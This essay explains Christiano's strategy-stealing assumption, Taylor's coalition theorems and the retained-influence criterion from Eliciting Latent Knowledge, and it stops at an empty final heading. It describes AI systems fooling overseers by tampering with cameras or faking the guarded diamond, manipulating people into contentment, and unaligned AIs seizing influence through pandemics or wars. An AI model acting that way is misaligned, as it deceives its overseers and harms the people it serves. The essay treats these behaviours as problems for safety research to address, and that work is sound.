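# The Strategy-Stealing Assumption and Judging AI Plans by the Influence People Keep

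## What it means to keep a share of the future

The strategy-stealing assumption, an idea in AI safety, holds that people whose AI works for them can match whatever a rival AI with other goals does to gain power, so the rival gains no ground on them in the long run. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, named the idea in 2019. Researchers use it to think about who will shape the far future if some powerful AI systems do not serve human purposes. It also supports a proposal for judging AI plans that are too complicated for people to check step by step.

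Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, supposes that unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues long-run goals people do not share, controls 1% of the world's resources and that people control the other 99%. There is a symmetry argument that people should then expect 99% of the long-run future to go to things they value. People can be divided into 99 groups, each holding as much as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, the world contains a hundred equal competitors. Each should end up with a hundredth of the total on average, so the 99 groups together should end up with 99%.

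An expected share of 99% could mean that people are sure to hold 99% of everything, or that they have a 99% chance of holding everything and a 1% chance of extinction. Most people would prefer one of these to the other, but the symmetry argument gives no way to distinguish them.

The argument also requires each group to gain influence as effectively as the AI. This condition comes from the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the long-run future, a group of people of about the same size has a similar strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible" influence. Christiano thinks this is "a good enough approximation" to reason from, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail.

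### Aligned and unaligned AI

A year earlier, in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano had defined an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He compares such an AI to a human assistant who works as hard as possible for an employer. An assistant who buys apples, wrongly thinking the employer prefers them to oranges, is still aligned in this sense because the assistant was trying to please the employer. The definition covers an AI's motives but not its knowledge or ability, so an aligned AI could build an unaligned one by mistake.

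The usual example of the opposite case involves paperclips. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described an AI that works to ensure there are a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants human flourishing. The two goals conflict because both sides need the same matter and energy, even if the AI isn't hostile to people.

Words such as "trying" and "wants" are loose when applied to a machine, and Christiano concedes that his definition is imprecise. He rejects the idea of fixing this by equating an AI's motive with the objective its developers trained it on, and draws an analogy with evolution. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to describe people as motivated to maximise their fitness.

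The 99 groups need aligned AI, because a group whose AI systems pursue paperclips does not really control the resources those systems manage. Christiano ranks misalignment as the most important way for the assumption to fail. If every very capable AI ended up pursuing paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who loves paperclips and useless to everybody else. The groups' AI must also be about as good at gaining influence as the unaligned AI, which alignment does not guarantee. A devoted assistant who keeps losing money is still aligned by the 2018 definition.

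### Influence that people can use later

Flexible influence is money, technology, position or any other power whose holder can decide later how to use it. Money in a bank account is flexible, while a fund that can only ever be spent on building cathedrals is not, however large it grows. Christiano asks for flexibility because people do not yet know what they want in the long run, and committing their resources now would tie those resources to their current best guess.

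A paperclip-maximising AI has no such difficulty, because its goal is fixed and it can put all its resources into that goal as soon as doing so is worthwhile. So the assumption includes the claim that people can turn a good plan for reaching some particular distant goal into a good plan for gaining general-purpose power. This seems nearly trivial for plans to make money. Christiano remarks that an aligned AI can copy an unaligned AI's strategy exactly, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead." It is less clear for other kinds of plan. He imagines a parliament with obscure rules, in which some manoeuvre happens to favour one set of values and a party with different values may have no equivalent.

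A group's share of influence is its flexible influence as a fraction of everyone's. The share and the amount can move in opposite directions. Suppose people hold 99 units and the unaligned AI holds 1. If people double their holdings to 198 while the AI increases its own a hundredfold to 100, people have twice as much influence as before, but their share falls from 99% to about 66%.

Christiano's picture of the far future explains why someone who has just become twice as rich might still mind if their share of the total has fallen. In his view, the outcome depends on what is physically possible and on how much weight different preferences carry. People today can hardly change what is possible, which mostly depends on distant stars. Settling space sooner would add a little, but human decisions shift the date by decades, while astronomical events take many millions of years. Short of causing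 their own extinction, people can change only the relative weight of preferences, which depends on each person's share of influence rather than the absolute amount they have.

Comparing people's position with the one they had before AI gives a very different result. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, makes this comparison in a model where people and AI divide one unit of resources. People who hold a share *x* get a payoff of 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people hold everything and *s* equals 1, so their payoff is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. With AI, they get the same payoff when *s* times *x* equals 1. If AI makes resources a hundred times as productive, a 1% share is enough to match it.

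People in that position have lost almost everything by Christiano's measure and nothing by Mohseni's, because the payoff in Mohseni's measure flattens out as resources grow. That payoff is a fairly good description of someone who wants a long and comfortable life, but a bad one of someone whose hopes for the future grow with the number of galaxies available. Mohseni claims only that the world before AI is the standard set by the hope that people and AI will go on benefiting each other, not that it is the right standard.

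People could keep their share of influence and still end up with a bad outcome. They could hold on to all of their 99% and use it foolishly, or be talked into wanting something they would once have found appalling. In the comments under Christiano's post, Wei Dai noted that people use "strategy-stealing assumption" for two claims. The narrow claim is that people can capture a similar amount of flexible influence, and the stronger one adds that capturing it would lead to an acceptable outcome. Christiano's post mostly argues for the narrow claim.

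### Where the name comes from

Strategy stealing is an older idea from the mathematics of two-player games. John Nash used it in the 1940s to analyze Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain of stones. Exactly one player must succeed, so the game cannot end in a draw. In Hex, an extra stone also never hurts the player who owns it.

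Suppose that Red moves first in Hex and that Blue has a strategy that always wins. Red can put a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then play as if Blue had moved first, following Blue's winning strategy with the two directions of the board swapped. If the strategy ever calls for the cell where the ignored stone sits, Red places a stone somewhere else and ignores that one instead. Red therefore wins, which contradicts the assumption that Blue's strategy always wins, so Blue has no such strategy. Since Hex has no draws, Red must have a winning strategy.

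Philip Henderson and a co-author point out in a paper on Hex that Nash's proof shows nothing about the nature of Red's winning strategy. Researchers needed computer search to find all the winning first moves on boards up to eight cells by eight. The argument also fails if any of its conditions is not met. In chess, an extra move can be a disadvantage, because some positions are safe only if the player does not have to move. In Go, the second player now usually receives compensation points, so the two sides are no longer interchangeable.

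The AI version has little in common with the Hex argument beyond the name and the appeal to symmetry. The Hex argument imagines a theft to prove that Blue has no winning strategy. In the AI case, people would copy a real plan or find an equivalent one, many parties would act at once, and a fraction of the future would be at stake instead of a win. Nothing would be stolen, since the unaligned AI would still have its plan after others copied it. The closest mathematical result is a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which shows that a large majority in a symmetric game can secure a share in proportion to its size. But an unaligned AI with some built-in advantage over people would be like the Go player who receives compensation points, and symmetry would then guarantee people nothing.

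Wei Dai complained that some readers of the term "strategy-stealing assumption" take "stealing" literally, and that "assumption" suggests a premise when researchers often mean the goal of making the world one in which people can match their rivals. Christiano replied that he had meant something to assume for the sake of an argument, as in "under a strategy-stealing assumption, this AI would result in an OK outcome", and that he would welcome a better name for the goal.

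### Why judging what people hold looks easier

The assumption matters mostly if people can't tell which of an AI's plans are good by reading them, and Christiano doubts that they will be able to for long. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he describes AI systems that have seen far more data about their fields than any person has, think very quickly and exist in great numbers. People who deploy an AI in some field now often have to understand both the field and the system fairly well. That work may be automated too, leaving fewer people who understand what the systems are doing.

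An AI that manages a large company might propose ten thousand linked contracts for reasons no director can follow. The directors can sign without understanding the plan, or refuse and give up whatever it would have gained them. Refusing every such plan puts the company at a disadvantage when a competitor accepts similar ones.

They might ignore the steps and judge the plan by its results, but the results that matter most may be very far in the future. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, argue that judging very long-term futures would require facts that an AI could not explain to people today and concepts that people do not yet have. One of their examples is whether some alien form of life has moral value. A person's score for a future that depends on such a question would not mean much.

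Christiano, Cotra and Xu think it may be enough to ask a simpler, more immediate question, which is whether people are safe and have room to grow wiser and decide the hard matters themselves. They argue that this question has no borderline cases in a world that is going well, because once it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong. The AI has to keep people safe, gain flexible influence on their behalf and use that influence once they have made up their minds, so it doesn't need to forecast what they will want centuries from now. This reasoning is the basis for a proposal to judge plans by the influence people keep.

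Judging how much influence people keep is easier than scoring the far future, but still hard. Cameras that seem to show healthy, contented people could be filming actors, or a video placed in front of the lens. An overseer therefore needs the AI to report truthfully what it knows about what is actually happening, and *Eliciting latent knowledge* is named after the unsolved problem of getting such reports. Influence is also harder to observe than health. Anyone can read a bank balance, but a director who nominally controls a company run by AI systems may not know whether an order would still have any effect.

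Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose something similar without the game theory in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper from the policy research organisation RAND. They name two prerequisites for humanity to benefit from AI. The first is an arrangement for coexistence in which people retain "meaningful agency", and the second is enough stability between competing powers to build that arrangement. Meaningful agency is a looser standard than a proportional share, since people could have a good deal of it with much less than 99% of the world's influence.

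Christiano thinks a majority with aligned AI can match its rivals closely enough for a proportional share to be a sensible default. Others expect careful and humane actors to lose ground because they will not copy a rival that is willing to gamble with extinction or threaten a plague. People may also lose their share without any hostile AI. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument Mohseni summarises, hold that states, economies and cultures have served people partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and that automation removes this reason. Others think a proportional share is the wrong target, since people could keep their share and still lose what they cared about, or lose most of their share and still live well.

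## The view that a majority can match its rivals

Christiano's symmetry argument rests on a theorem by Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, about a game in which players divide a fixed reward. Taylor proves that a large majority can secure its share by copying what the minority does. The proof is sound and uses very little mathematics, but it is much harder to say how closely the competition between people and AI resembles the game.

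### Taylor's game

Every player picks one action from the same list, and a rule then divides one unit of reward among them. The rule can depend on everyone's actions and on some fact about the world, *X*, that the players may not know. In Taylor's notation, player *i* receives *s*ᵢ(*X*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), where *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the actions of the *n* players. No share can be negative, and the shares always add up to one, so this is a unit-sum game, in which players can gain only at each other's expense. The game is symmetric if the rule ignores who the players are, so that when two players swap actions, they also swap shares and everyone else's share stays the same.

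Taylor had explained the role of *X* in an earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, with an example about the colour of the sun. Suppose the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and people disagree about which, and no argument can settle the disagreement. Some solar panels absorb green light and others absorb blue. An AI has to buy panels for a user who has no opinion.

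The AI can copy what everyone else is buying. If 60% of all panels absorb green, it spends 60% of the user's budget on green panels and 40% on blue ones. An undecided user with a tenth of the world's panel budget then produces a tenth of the world's solar energy whichever colour the sun turns, though someone with a firm belief could do better by betting on it. Taylor thinks the same method works for other matters on which investors differ, such as how much to value distant years and which parts of the universe to settle.

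A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, and its policy gives the probability of each choice. Taylor's main result, Theorem 2, holds for any whole number *k* greater than 1. If a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, then for any policies the other players use, it has a policy that earns it at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the reward on average, whatever the value of *X*. With *k* = 100, a coalition of 99% of the players can expect at least 99% of the reward.

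### The proof, with 99 players against one

Suppose a lone player picks action A 70% of the time and action B 30% of the time, and the other 99 players know these odds. Each of the 99 makes a separate random draw with the same odds. All 100 players are now choosing independently with identical odds, and the rule treats them alike for every value of *X*, so they all have the same expected portion whatever *X* is. The portions add up to one, so each player expects a hundredth and the coalition of 99 expects 99 hundredths.

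The separate draws are essential. Suppose the whole reward goes to whoever picked the least popular action, or is split equally if everyone picked the same one. If the 99 players shared a single draw, they would all pick A or all pick B. The lone player would differ from them 42% of the time and take the whole reward each time. If the 99 drew separately, the lone player would get 1% of the reward on average.

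The same proof works against a bigger minority. If 75 players face 25, the 75 divide into three groups of 25, and each group copies the minority's joint policy, including any coordination among its members. The four groups expect a quarter each. When the numbers don't divide evenly, the leftover players add nothing to the guarantee. A coalition of 70 facing 30 can make two groups of 30, with ten players left over, so it is guaranteed two thirds, a little less than its 70% of the players.

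The guarantee therefore rises in steps, from a half to two thirds to three quarters and so on. A coalition with just under two thirds of the players has a guarantee of only a half, almost 17 percentage points below its share of the players. For a coalition with about 99% of the players, the gap is at most about a hundredth of a percentage point.

### A majority that gets less than its share

A better proof could not remove these steps. In the discussion of Taylor's post, readers devised a five-player game that shows why. Each player picks red or blue. Those who pick the more popular colour pay one dollar each, and the others split the money equally. Three players form one coalition and two form another, and the two coalitions always pick different colours.

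The three can respond by all picking the same colour or by splitting two to one. If they all pick blue, four players are on blue and one is on red. The red player, a member of the pair, collects $4 and that player's partner pays $1, so the pair gains $3 at the expense of the three. If two of the three pick blue and one picks red, three players are on blue and two are on red. The two red players collect $1.50 each, and the pair finishes 50 cents ahead.

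Adding 1 to each player's payoff and dividing by 5 turns these dollar payoffs into a unit-sum game. A player who paid a dollar then gets (−1 + 1)/5 = 0, and the winners share the whole reward equally.

| Choice of the three players | The three, in dollars | The pair, in dollars | The three, share of reward | The pair, share of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one colour | −3 | +3 | 0 | 1 |
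| Two on one colour, one on the other | −0.50 | +0.50 | ½ | ½ |

The three make up 60% of the players but can never get more than half the reward, even if they see the pair's colours before choosing their own. Half is the share Theorem 2 guarantees them. Two of the three can match the pair by picking red and blue, but the third has to pick one of those colours too, which makes it the losing colour.

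Larger versions of the game come close to the worst case. In a version with ten colours, a minority of ten players, each on a different colour, faces a majority of 19. The majority has too few players to put two on every colour, so the least popular colour has at most one of them alongside one of the ten. The majority therefore gets at most 50% of the reward, despite having about 66% of the players.

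A simple majority is not enough for the symmetry argument to give people a proportional share. The shortfall hardly matters in Christiano's example, where people hold 99% of the world's resources, but it would matter a great deal if unaligned AI held a third or more.

In other games a majority can do much better than its share. Theorem 1 states that, for any number of players, there is a symmetric game in which any majority can take as close to the whole reward as one likes. Suppose each player chooses one of 1,000 actions, and the reward goes to the players who chose the most popular one. A coalition of 51 out of 100 players secretly agrees on an action picked at random. Each of the 49 outsiders has one chance in 1,000 of choosing the same action, so the coalition expects more than 99.9% of the reward. Taylor concludes that there is no good general strategy for a coalition without a majority,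 so the mathematics protects people only while they hold most of the world's influence.

### What has to be true for the proof to work

The first requirement is symmetry. If a rule favoured one player, or only one player could take some action, it would not follow that all the groups expect the same portion. The total reward must also stay constant. If a player could destroy part of it, or threaten to, equal treatment would no longer imply that a minority's gain is limited to its share.

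The majority must know its rivals' policy, meaning the probability of each action they might take, but not which actions they end up taking. It needs this because it doesn't know *X*. If it did, and the list of actions were finite, the minimax theorem would give it a single policy that secures the same share against every possible rival, so it could ignore their plans. Without knowing *X*, the majority has to choose its actions with the same probabilities as its rivals.

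Taylor's setup also excludes rivals who know *X*, because it doesn't let rivals' odds vary with *X*. An AI that had secretly learned the sun would turn green would buy only green panels. People who kept copying a 60–40 mix would fall behind it, unless they noticed the change in its purchases and still had money to spend.

Taylor also thought a small coalition could probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which makes it implausible that a large coalition could keep a random choice secret, as the 51 players do in the game with 1,000 actions. Theorem 2 doesn't depend on such a secret. Each copying group has to coordinate only among its own members, and only as well as the minority does. But the majority may never learn the policy Theorem 2 requires it to copy, because a small group is hard to spy on.

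Taylor's other worry is that the results of real actions depend on circumstances. In the game, an action is the same for every player, but in the world a company beside a harbour might get rich by building a shipyard, while an inland company that copied it would go bankrupt. To apply the theorem, Taylor suggests treating each "action" as a rule for turning one's own circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. The inland company would then copy something like "build whatever your location is best for". Taylor admits that it isn't obvious how to infer such a rule from watching another agent, and leaves the question open.

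### From the game to the world

Christiano's case for applying the result starts from his view that people today mostly affect how much weight different preferences get, not which futures are possible. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* he adds that groups with different preferences should eventually reach efficient outcomes, meaning ones that can't be improved for everyone, because otherwise they would all have a reason to agree to something better. The remaining question is which efficient outcome comes about, and that resembles dividing Taylor's fixed reward. Christiano says this is "not obvious", particularly because bargaining can fail.

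Taylor reasons similarly in her earlier post. She expects the fraction of the universe that people can use to be close to the fraction of power they hold when space settlement begins, unless something like a severe nuclear winter ruins everyone's chance of settling space.

People also have to be able to copy the methods a rival uses to gain power. Christiano thinks most ways of gathering resources are as easy to copy as investments. Alliances are a less obvious case, because someone may prefer to work with people who share their values, which directs influence to those people. Others can do the same as long as their own values are at least as common, so a majority can copy a minority's alliances but not the reverse.

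An essay on the same subject, *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, uses an investment example to show how much depends on being able to copy a rival's strategy. An investor with $100 accidentally gives $50 to a rival firm, which triples its money every year while the investor doubles theirs. The rival has 60% of the combined wealth after one year, 88% after five and 98% after ten. At those rates, a rival that began with 1% would overtake the investor in the twelfth year. People who start with nearly all the resources are safe only if they can grow them about as fast as the AI grows its own.

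The essay then describes a hedge fund with a million dollars that mistakenly hands $100,000 to a competitor. The fund can divide its remaining $900,000 among nine funds of $100,000 each and have all of them do what the competitor does. Each should expect about the same returns as the competitor, so together they should keep at least 90% of the wealth. This is Taylor's proof with *k* = 10. Splitting up lets the majority follow strategies that work only for small sums, which a single large fund might not be able to do.

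Hedge funds, however, work to hide their strategies, and the essay suggests that AI systems might have strategies that people cannot conceive of. People may also understand a strategy but be unable to carry it out. For example, the Go program AlphaGo searches through huge numbers of possible sequences of moves, which no human player can do even if they understand the method.

How much a description of a strategy helps depends on how detailed it is and how capable its user is. A fund without machine-learning engineers gains nothing from knowing that a competitor trains a model on financial data, but it could use the competitor's source code and data by running the program. A very capable fund might need only the instruction to make as much money as possible. For this reason, the essay's author sees interpretability research, which studies how AI systems work internally, as a way for people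 to understand AI strategies well enough to use them.

Some plans help only the AI. For example, a paperclip-maximising AI might gain power if everyone died, but people couldn't benefit from copying that plan. The essay proposes copying the way the AI thinks up clever plans instead of the plans themselves. This is close to Taylor's suggestion that actions should stand for rules that different players can apply to their own circumstances. Nobody has explained how to do the copying in either case.

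Wei Dai argued in the comments under *The strategy-stealing assumption* that an AI that defers to its user will respect the user's mistakes, such as not adopting a subtle strategy because the user doesn't understand it. He thought it was unjustified, without a detailed account of what people and their AI would do when they copy a strategy, to assume by default that they would succeed.

Christiano answered that users need not choose the strategy. A user would tell the AI something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than telling it to start a car company, and the AI would know how to do it. He had in mind an AI trained to know everything that unaligned AIs know about which resources are useful. This answer is reasonable if such training works, but it makes the assumption depend on a method for building AI that Christiano was still developing.

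### Eleven ways for the assumption to fail

Most of Christiano's post lists objections to his own idea. He gives an opinion on nearly all of them but no probabilities.

| Way of failing | What goes wrong | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI alignment | People can build smart AI but cannot make it pursue their goals | The most important way for the assumption to fail |
| 2. Value drift over generations | Later generations want different things from the people who hold influence now | The most obvious failure in history, but not a great worry for him |
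| 3. Other alignment problems | Institutions pursue agendas of their own, and some values make institutions more effective | A real problem, though less worrying than AI alignment |
| 4. Human fragility | People's AI has to keep them alive, so a rival can gain by threatening them | A big extra liability; storing people to revive later would be workable but almost certainly unnecessary |
| 5. Persuasion as fragility | A rival can change what people want instead of attacking them | Easier to defend against than physical attack, but isolation may cost more than people will pay |
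| 6. Asymmetric persuasion | Some values are easier to talk people into than others | More important than fragility, because it matters before powerful AI exists |
| 7. Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority demands an equal split and threatens to destroy the world otherwise | No strong view; it could be a big deal |
| 8. Recklessness | Actors who don't mind destruction can take gambles that others refuse | Not a big deal, though he could easily be wrong |
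| 9. Short-term unity and coordination | AI systems with explicit goals can pool their resources more efficiently than people can | Probably not a big problem, since people have adequate ways to share control |
| 10. Simulations | People may have much of their influence through simulated worlds, where the best strategy could be strange | Rarely thinks about it; sees no obvious way for it to break the assumption |
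| 11. Other preferences | People spend resources on things other than the long-run future | Mostly a one-time advantage for AI, but he is not confident |

In the comments under *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano added a twelfth way the assumption could fail. People may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Even if researchers know how to align AI, many people may not bother, and whatever values their systems end up with will gain influence.

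He is relaxed about roughly half of the original eleven items, but a list this long is worrying even if each item is unlikely to matter. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of ruining people's position, people would escape all eleven only 31% of the time. Nobody has estimated the real chances, and the items clearly overlap.

Lukas Finnveden, a researcher on AI risk, grouped the items on the list by cause. One cause is that some goals make influence easier to gather, which accounts for items 1, 3 and 9 and part of items 4, 5 and 6. Developers may find it easier to build AI that pursues goals they can easily check, and the same may be true of people who build institutions. Simple goals are easier to coordinate around, some values are easier to argue for, and others need living people to work out what they imply. Several of these items stem from the advantage of having a simple, easily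 checked goal, so a solution to one might help with the others.

Finnveden puts items 7 and 8 together because Taylor's argument applies only if the total is constant. A group might threaten to destroy value or want others to have less. He also mentions shared protections, such as efforts to avoid extinction. A small group benefits from these as much as a large one but has less reason to contribute, so it can leave them to the majority and end up with more than its share.

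His remaining group covers people's other wishes, which are to stay alive, keep in touch with the world without losing their minds, and enjoy their lives along the way. This group includes item 11 and the rest of items 4, 5 and 6. He leaves out items 2 and 10.

Finnveden's groups correspond well to Taylor's conditions. An advantage for simple goals breaks the symmetry, threats and free-riding mean the total is no longer constant, and people with other wishes are not playing purely for the reward that the game divides. But neither Christiano's list nor Finnveden's grouping has a separate entry for the possibility that people never find out what the AI is doing, or find out but cannot adapt its strategy to their own position. These were the problems that worried Taylor, and they arise almost immediately in the hedge-fund analogy.

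### Approximation or mistake

After listing eleven failures, Christiano still treats the assumption as a good enough approximation. He advises acting as if it were true, then studying the risk from each failure separately. He finds the assumption useful because it makes alignment an easier target: researchers only have to build an AI that lets people keep pace with their rivals, not one that knows what a good future looks like. He says this is an important part of why he thinks alignment is solvable. He also allows that anyone who found enough failures might eventually stop treating the assumption as a default.

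Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks the problems on the list are already enough to reject the assumption. He accepts that if people with aligned AI hold half the world's resources and can do anything the unaligned AIs can do, they should end up with half of the long-run future. But he denies that they could do everything the AIs can. Unaligned AIs could use wars, pandemics and food shortages against people, who have no equivalent weapon. People would also quarrel among themselves, and their AI might be weaker because of the restrictions that keep it safe. Byrnes thinks Christiano's post is excellent in its details but should have ended by calling the assumption "more-or-less totally false" and not worth more of anyone's time.

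By Christiano's own account, the assumption does badly as a forecast, because the failure he considers most important is a failure to align AI at all, and that remains an open problem. People who still use the idea mostly use it to work out which failures apply in a given situation and how large each one is, much as an economist may start from a perfectly competitive market while knowing that no market is like that. This works when the corrections are small enough to make one at a time. Christiano's opinions on the eleven failures are one person's guesses, and he says he could be wrong about several of the ones he dismisses.

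Wei Dai pointed out that working to make the strategy-stealing assumption true is sensible only if success would give people most of what they want and isn't too hard to achieve. Otherwise it might be better to seek an early lead big enough to prevent unaligned AI from arising, or an agreement among governments to do the same.

Christiano expects that in practice a large majority would not have to rely on copying, because it could stop a minority from doing harm. Taylor's game with 1,000 actions is an extreme case, in which 51 players act together and leave the other 49 almost nothing. The 51 had to agree on an action without the others finding out, and Taylor doubted that a large coalition could keep that kind of secret from a small one.

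## The proposal to judge plans by the influence people keep

If a majority with aligned AI can keep pace with its rivals, that AI can leave the far future for people to judge later. Christiano, Cotra and Xu turn this idea into a way of scoring an AI's plans in the appendices of *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They call it indirect normativity, which means giving an AI its goal through a process of human judgement instead of a description of what is good.

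They warn that their definition is not fully precise and may not be desirable. They wrote it to show that truthful answers to fairly simple questions might be enough to guide a very powerful AI.

### Questions people already understand

The main example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* is an AI that operates the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera will show after each one, and carries out the sequence whose predicted footage a person likes best. Most sequences are too complicated for the person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that the footage looks fine after a thief has taken the diamond.

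An AI that correctly predicts footage from a tampered camera must have worked out that something would happen to the camera. So the person could ask the AI whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If it truthfully answered no, the person could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu restrict themselves to questions that already mean something to the person asking and have a clear right answer. In one of their examples, an AI might represent the world as constantly changing physical fields, but if someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago, and nobody has touched it, the AI should say yes. If someone has swapped the chair for a perfect copy, it would be plainly false to say that it looks the same because nothing happened to it, even if the swap used technology that no person understands.

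The same goes for people who look healthy on camera. The AI has to tell an ordinary day from a staged one, but it doesn't have to explain how the deception worked. It also doesn't have to correct its overseers' mistaken scientific beliefs. If they believe that bad air causes flu, it can answer their questions without teaching them about viruses.

People can't yet score the far future, so they can't answer "How good are the consequences of this plan?" The proposal therefore has to build its overall verdict on a plan from people's answers to many small questions.

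### The chain of delegates

Suppose Ruth's AI is choosing between several actions. For each action, it predicts what Ruth's life will be like 24 hours later, and Ruth compares these possible future selves by asking what happened to them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives an example in which the AI either locks the door or leaves it open, and the person tomorrow has either been fed or missed a meal. Ruth would prefer to be the one who was fed, and she doesn't try to work out which version of tomorrow leads to a better century.

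She then picks the future self she would most trust to make the next decision. That self picks a successor in the same way, and so on for a very long time. The last self in the chain judges the actions the AI was originally considering, and the AI takes the one it expects her to like best. The AI has to predict what all the later selves would say, because only the first Ruth is there to be asked.

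Each delegate judges only the next day, so every question is about something she can understand, such as whether she ate, whether anyone hurt her, and whether she is still free to leave the house. By 2060 Ruth may live among things that would have baffled her in 2026, but she will have had decades to get used to them. The chain replaces a judgement that no one alive today could make with a long series of ordinary ones.

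Ruth might choose someone other than herself if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely, and she could even choose a machine. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe a single person for simplicity, but they think the same reasoning applies to a family, a company or a government.

A chain of daily choices that covers a hundred years has about 36,500 links. If each choice had a one in 100,000 chance of sending Ruth permanently off course, the chance of going wrong at some point in the century would be about 31%. *Eliciting latent knowledge* compares the chain to a "bucket brigade" and accepts the risk because people already live this way. Someone who decides today how to spend tomorrow is also deciding, in a small way, what kind of person will make the next decision. But a familiar risk can still be large, and ordinary life has never tested whether people's values stay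 sensible for thousands of years.

The AI can't predict what the last delegate will think about art or alien life, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that it can predict that she will be unhappy if she has come to harm, or if she finally decides what she wants and her AI has no power to get it for her. This leads to the retained-influence criterion, which is to judge a plan by whether people stay safe and keep their share of influence. An AI can apply this test long before people know how they want to use that influence.

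They also argue that the strange, repetitive reasoning in the chain doesn't put the aligned AI at a disadvantage. An unaligned AI that wants to shape the far future also has to gather resources for later copies of itself, which will do the same for still later copies. The aligned AI's one extra task is to understand what people mean by "safe" and how they want to change.

### Keeping the judge out of the judged world

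Suppose the people living in a predicted future scored that future. An AI could then get a high score by making those people easy to please, which might be much simpler than making money for them in a competitive economy. For example, a plan that left Ruth poor and cheerful would score higher than one that left her rich and slightly dissatisfied.

For this reason, *Eliciting latent knowledge* has people in one possible future judge a different one, which they learn about by asking the AI questions. The AI then gains nothing by manipulating Ruth into contentment, because someone else sets the score and can find out that she has lost her savings. The idea of separating the evaluators from the future they judge comes from earlier work on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards. Researchers had worried that such an AI might corrupt its own reward signal.

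One problem with this separation is that the outside judge may have different preferences from anyone in the world being judged. Jonathan Uesato, who has written about this part of the proposal, raises a more serious problem. Futures with advanced AI would be full of technologies, ideologies and social norms that an outside judge has never met, so the judge might not be able to tell whether the people there are happy because things went well or because someone manipulated them. The judge might then go by how happy they seem, which would let the AI again raise its score by making people easy to please. Uesato calls this "hindsight creep".

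Christiano agreed that real cases would be hard to recognise. He and his colleagues use "flourishing-prime" for futures that look almost exactly like flourishing but are not. But he thought making the judgements in a chain would keep them manageable. A person in 2028 decides whether 2029 looks good, and the person in 2029, whom the person in 2028 has already approved, decides about 2030. He found the process "a bit scary" but no worse than the way people already plan their lives.

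This is a good answer to the worry that the future will be unfamiliar, but it makes the judge less independent of what they are judging. The judge in 2029 has already lived through a year of whatever the AI did. An AI, or a rival, that changed people by an imperceptible amount each year could pass every check. The proposal defends against such manipulation separately, by comparing the conclusions people would reach across many futures that look equally good to them.

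A reader asked how the last delegate could judge an action taken long ago in Ruth's life, since she would be busy with her own. Christiano replied that each delegate should ideally say only what she wants her own future to look like. If the AI could not deliver that future because it had gathered too few resources earlier, the procedure would go back and favour a path on which it had gathered more.

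Christiano admitted that the strong form of this probably can't work. A delegate might become wiser and realise that her world was the result of an early mistake. If she says so, the AI will choose a different path and she will never exist, so she has a reason to say that all is well. If enough delegates do this, the AI no longer has much reason to gather influence for them, which the proposal was meant to give it. Christiano saw no way to restore that reason without giving up the separation that guards against manipulation.

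### An invented example with two plans

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people hold 99 units of wealth, unaligned AI systems hold 1, and influence is proportional to wealth. An aligned AI proposes two plans. Plan A makes people ten times as rich but leaves them only 40% of all influence, because the unaligned systems' wealth grows even faster. Plan B only doubles people's wealth but leaves them 95% of all influence.

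| | Start | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's wealth | 99 | 990 | 198 |
| Rivals' wealth | 1 | 1,485 | about 10 |
| People's share of influence | 99% | 40% | 95% |
| Rank by people's wealth at the end | | 1st | 2nd |
| Rank by retained influence | | 2nd | 1st |

A judge who looks at how well off people are when the plans finish will choose Plan A, which leaves them five times as rich as Plan B. A judge who thinks extra wealth matters less as people get richer will still choose Plan A. Mohseni's payoff formula, which has these diminishing returns, gives almost 1 for Plan A and about 0.86 for Plan B.

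The retained-influence criterion favours Plan B if people are equally safe under both plans. If the competition eventually ends with everyone dividing a fixed total in proportion to their influence, people get 95% of it after Plan B and 40% after Plan A, or about 2.4 times as much. Plan A would be better for people only if it made the eventual total more than about 2.4 times as large, and Christiano thinks that people can hardly change the total. By the same criterion, a plan that left people no richer but kept their share at 99% would rank above both, which is hard to accept unless one is fairly sure that the share is what matters.

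Ruth's 24-hour judgement alone would not favour Plan B, because Plan A leaves her richer tomorrow and probably the day after. The loss appears much later, when a delegate asks for something the AI can't provide because rivals control 60% of the world's influence. The chain ranks Plan B first only if the AI foresees this disappointment and counts it against Plan A from the start. The criterion is a shortcut to the conclusion the chain should reach, and its reliability depends on how accurately the AI forecasts who will hold power and how honestly it reports that forecast.

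### What has to be true

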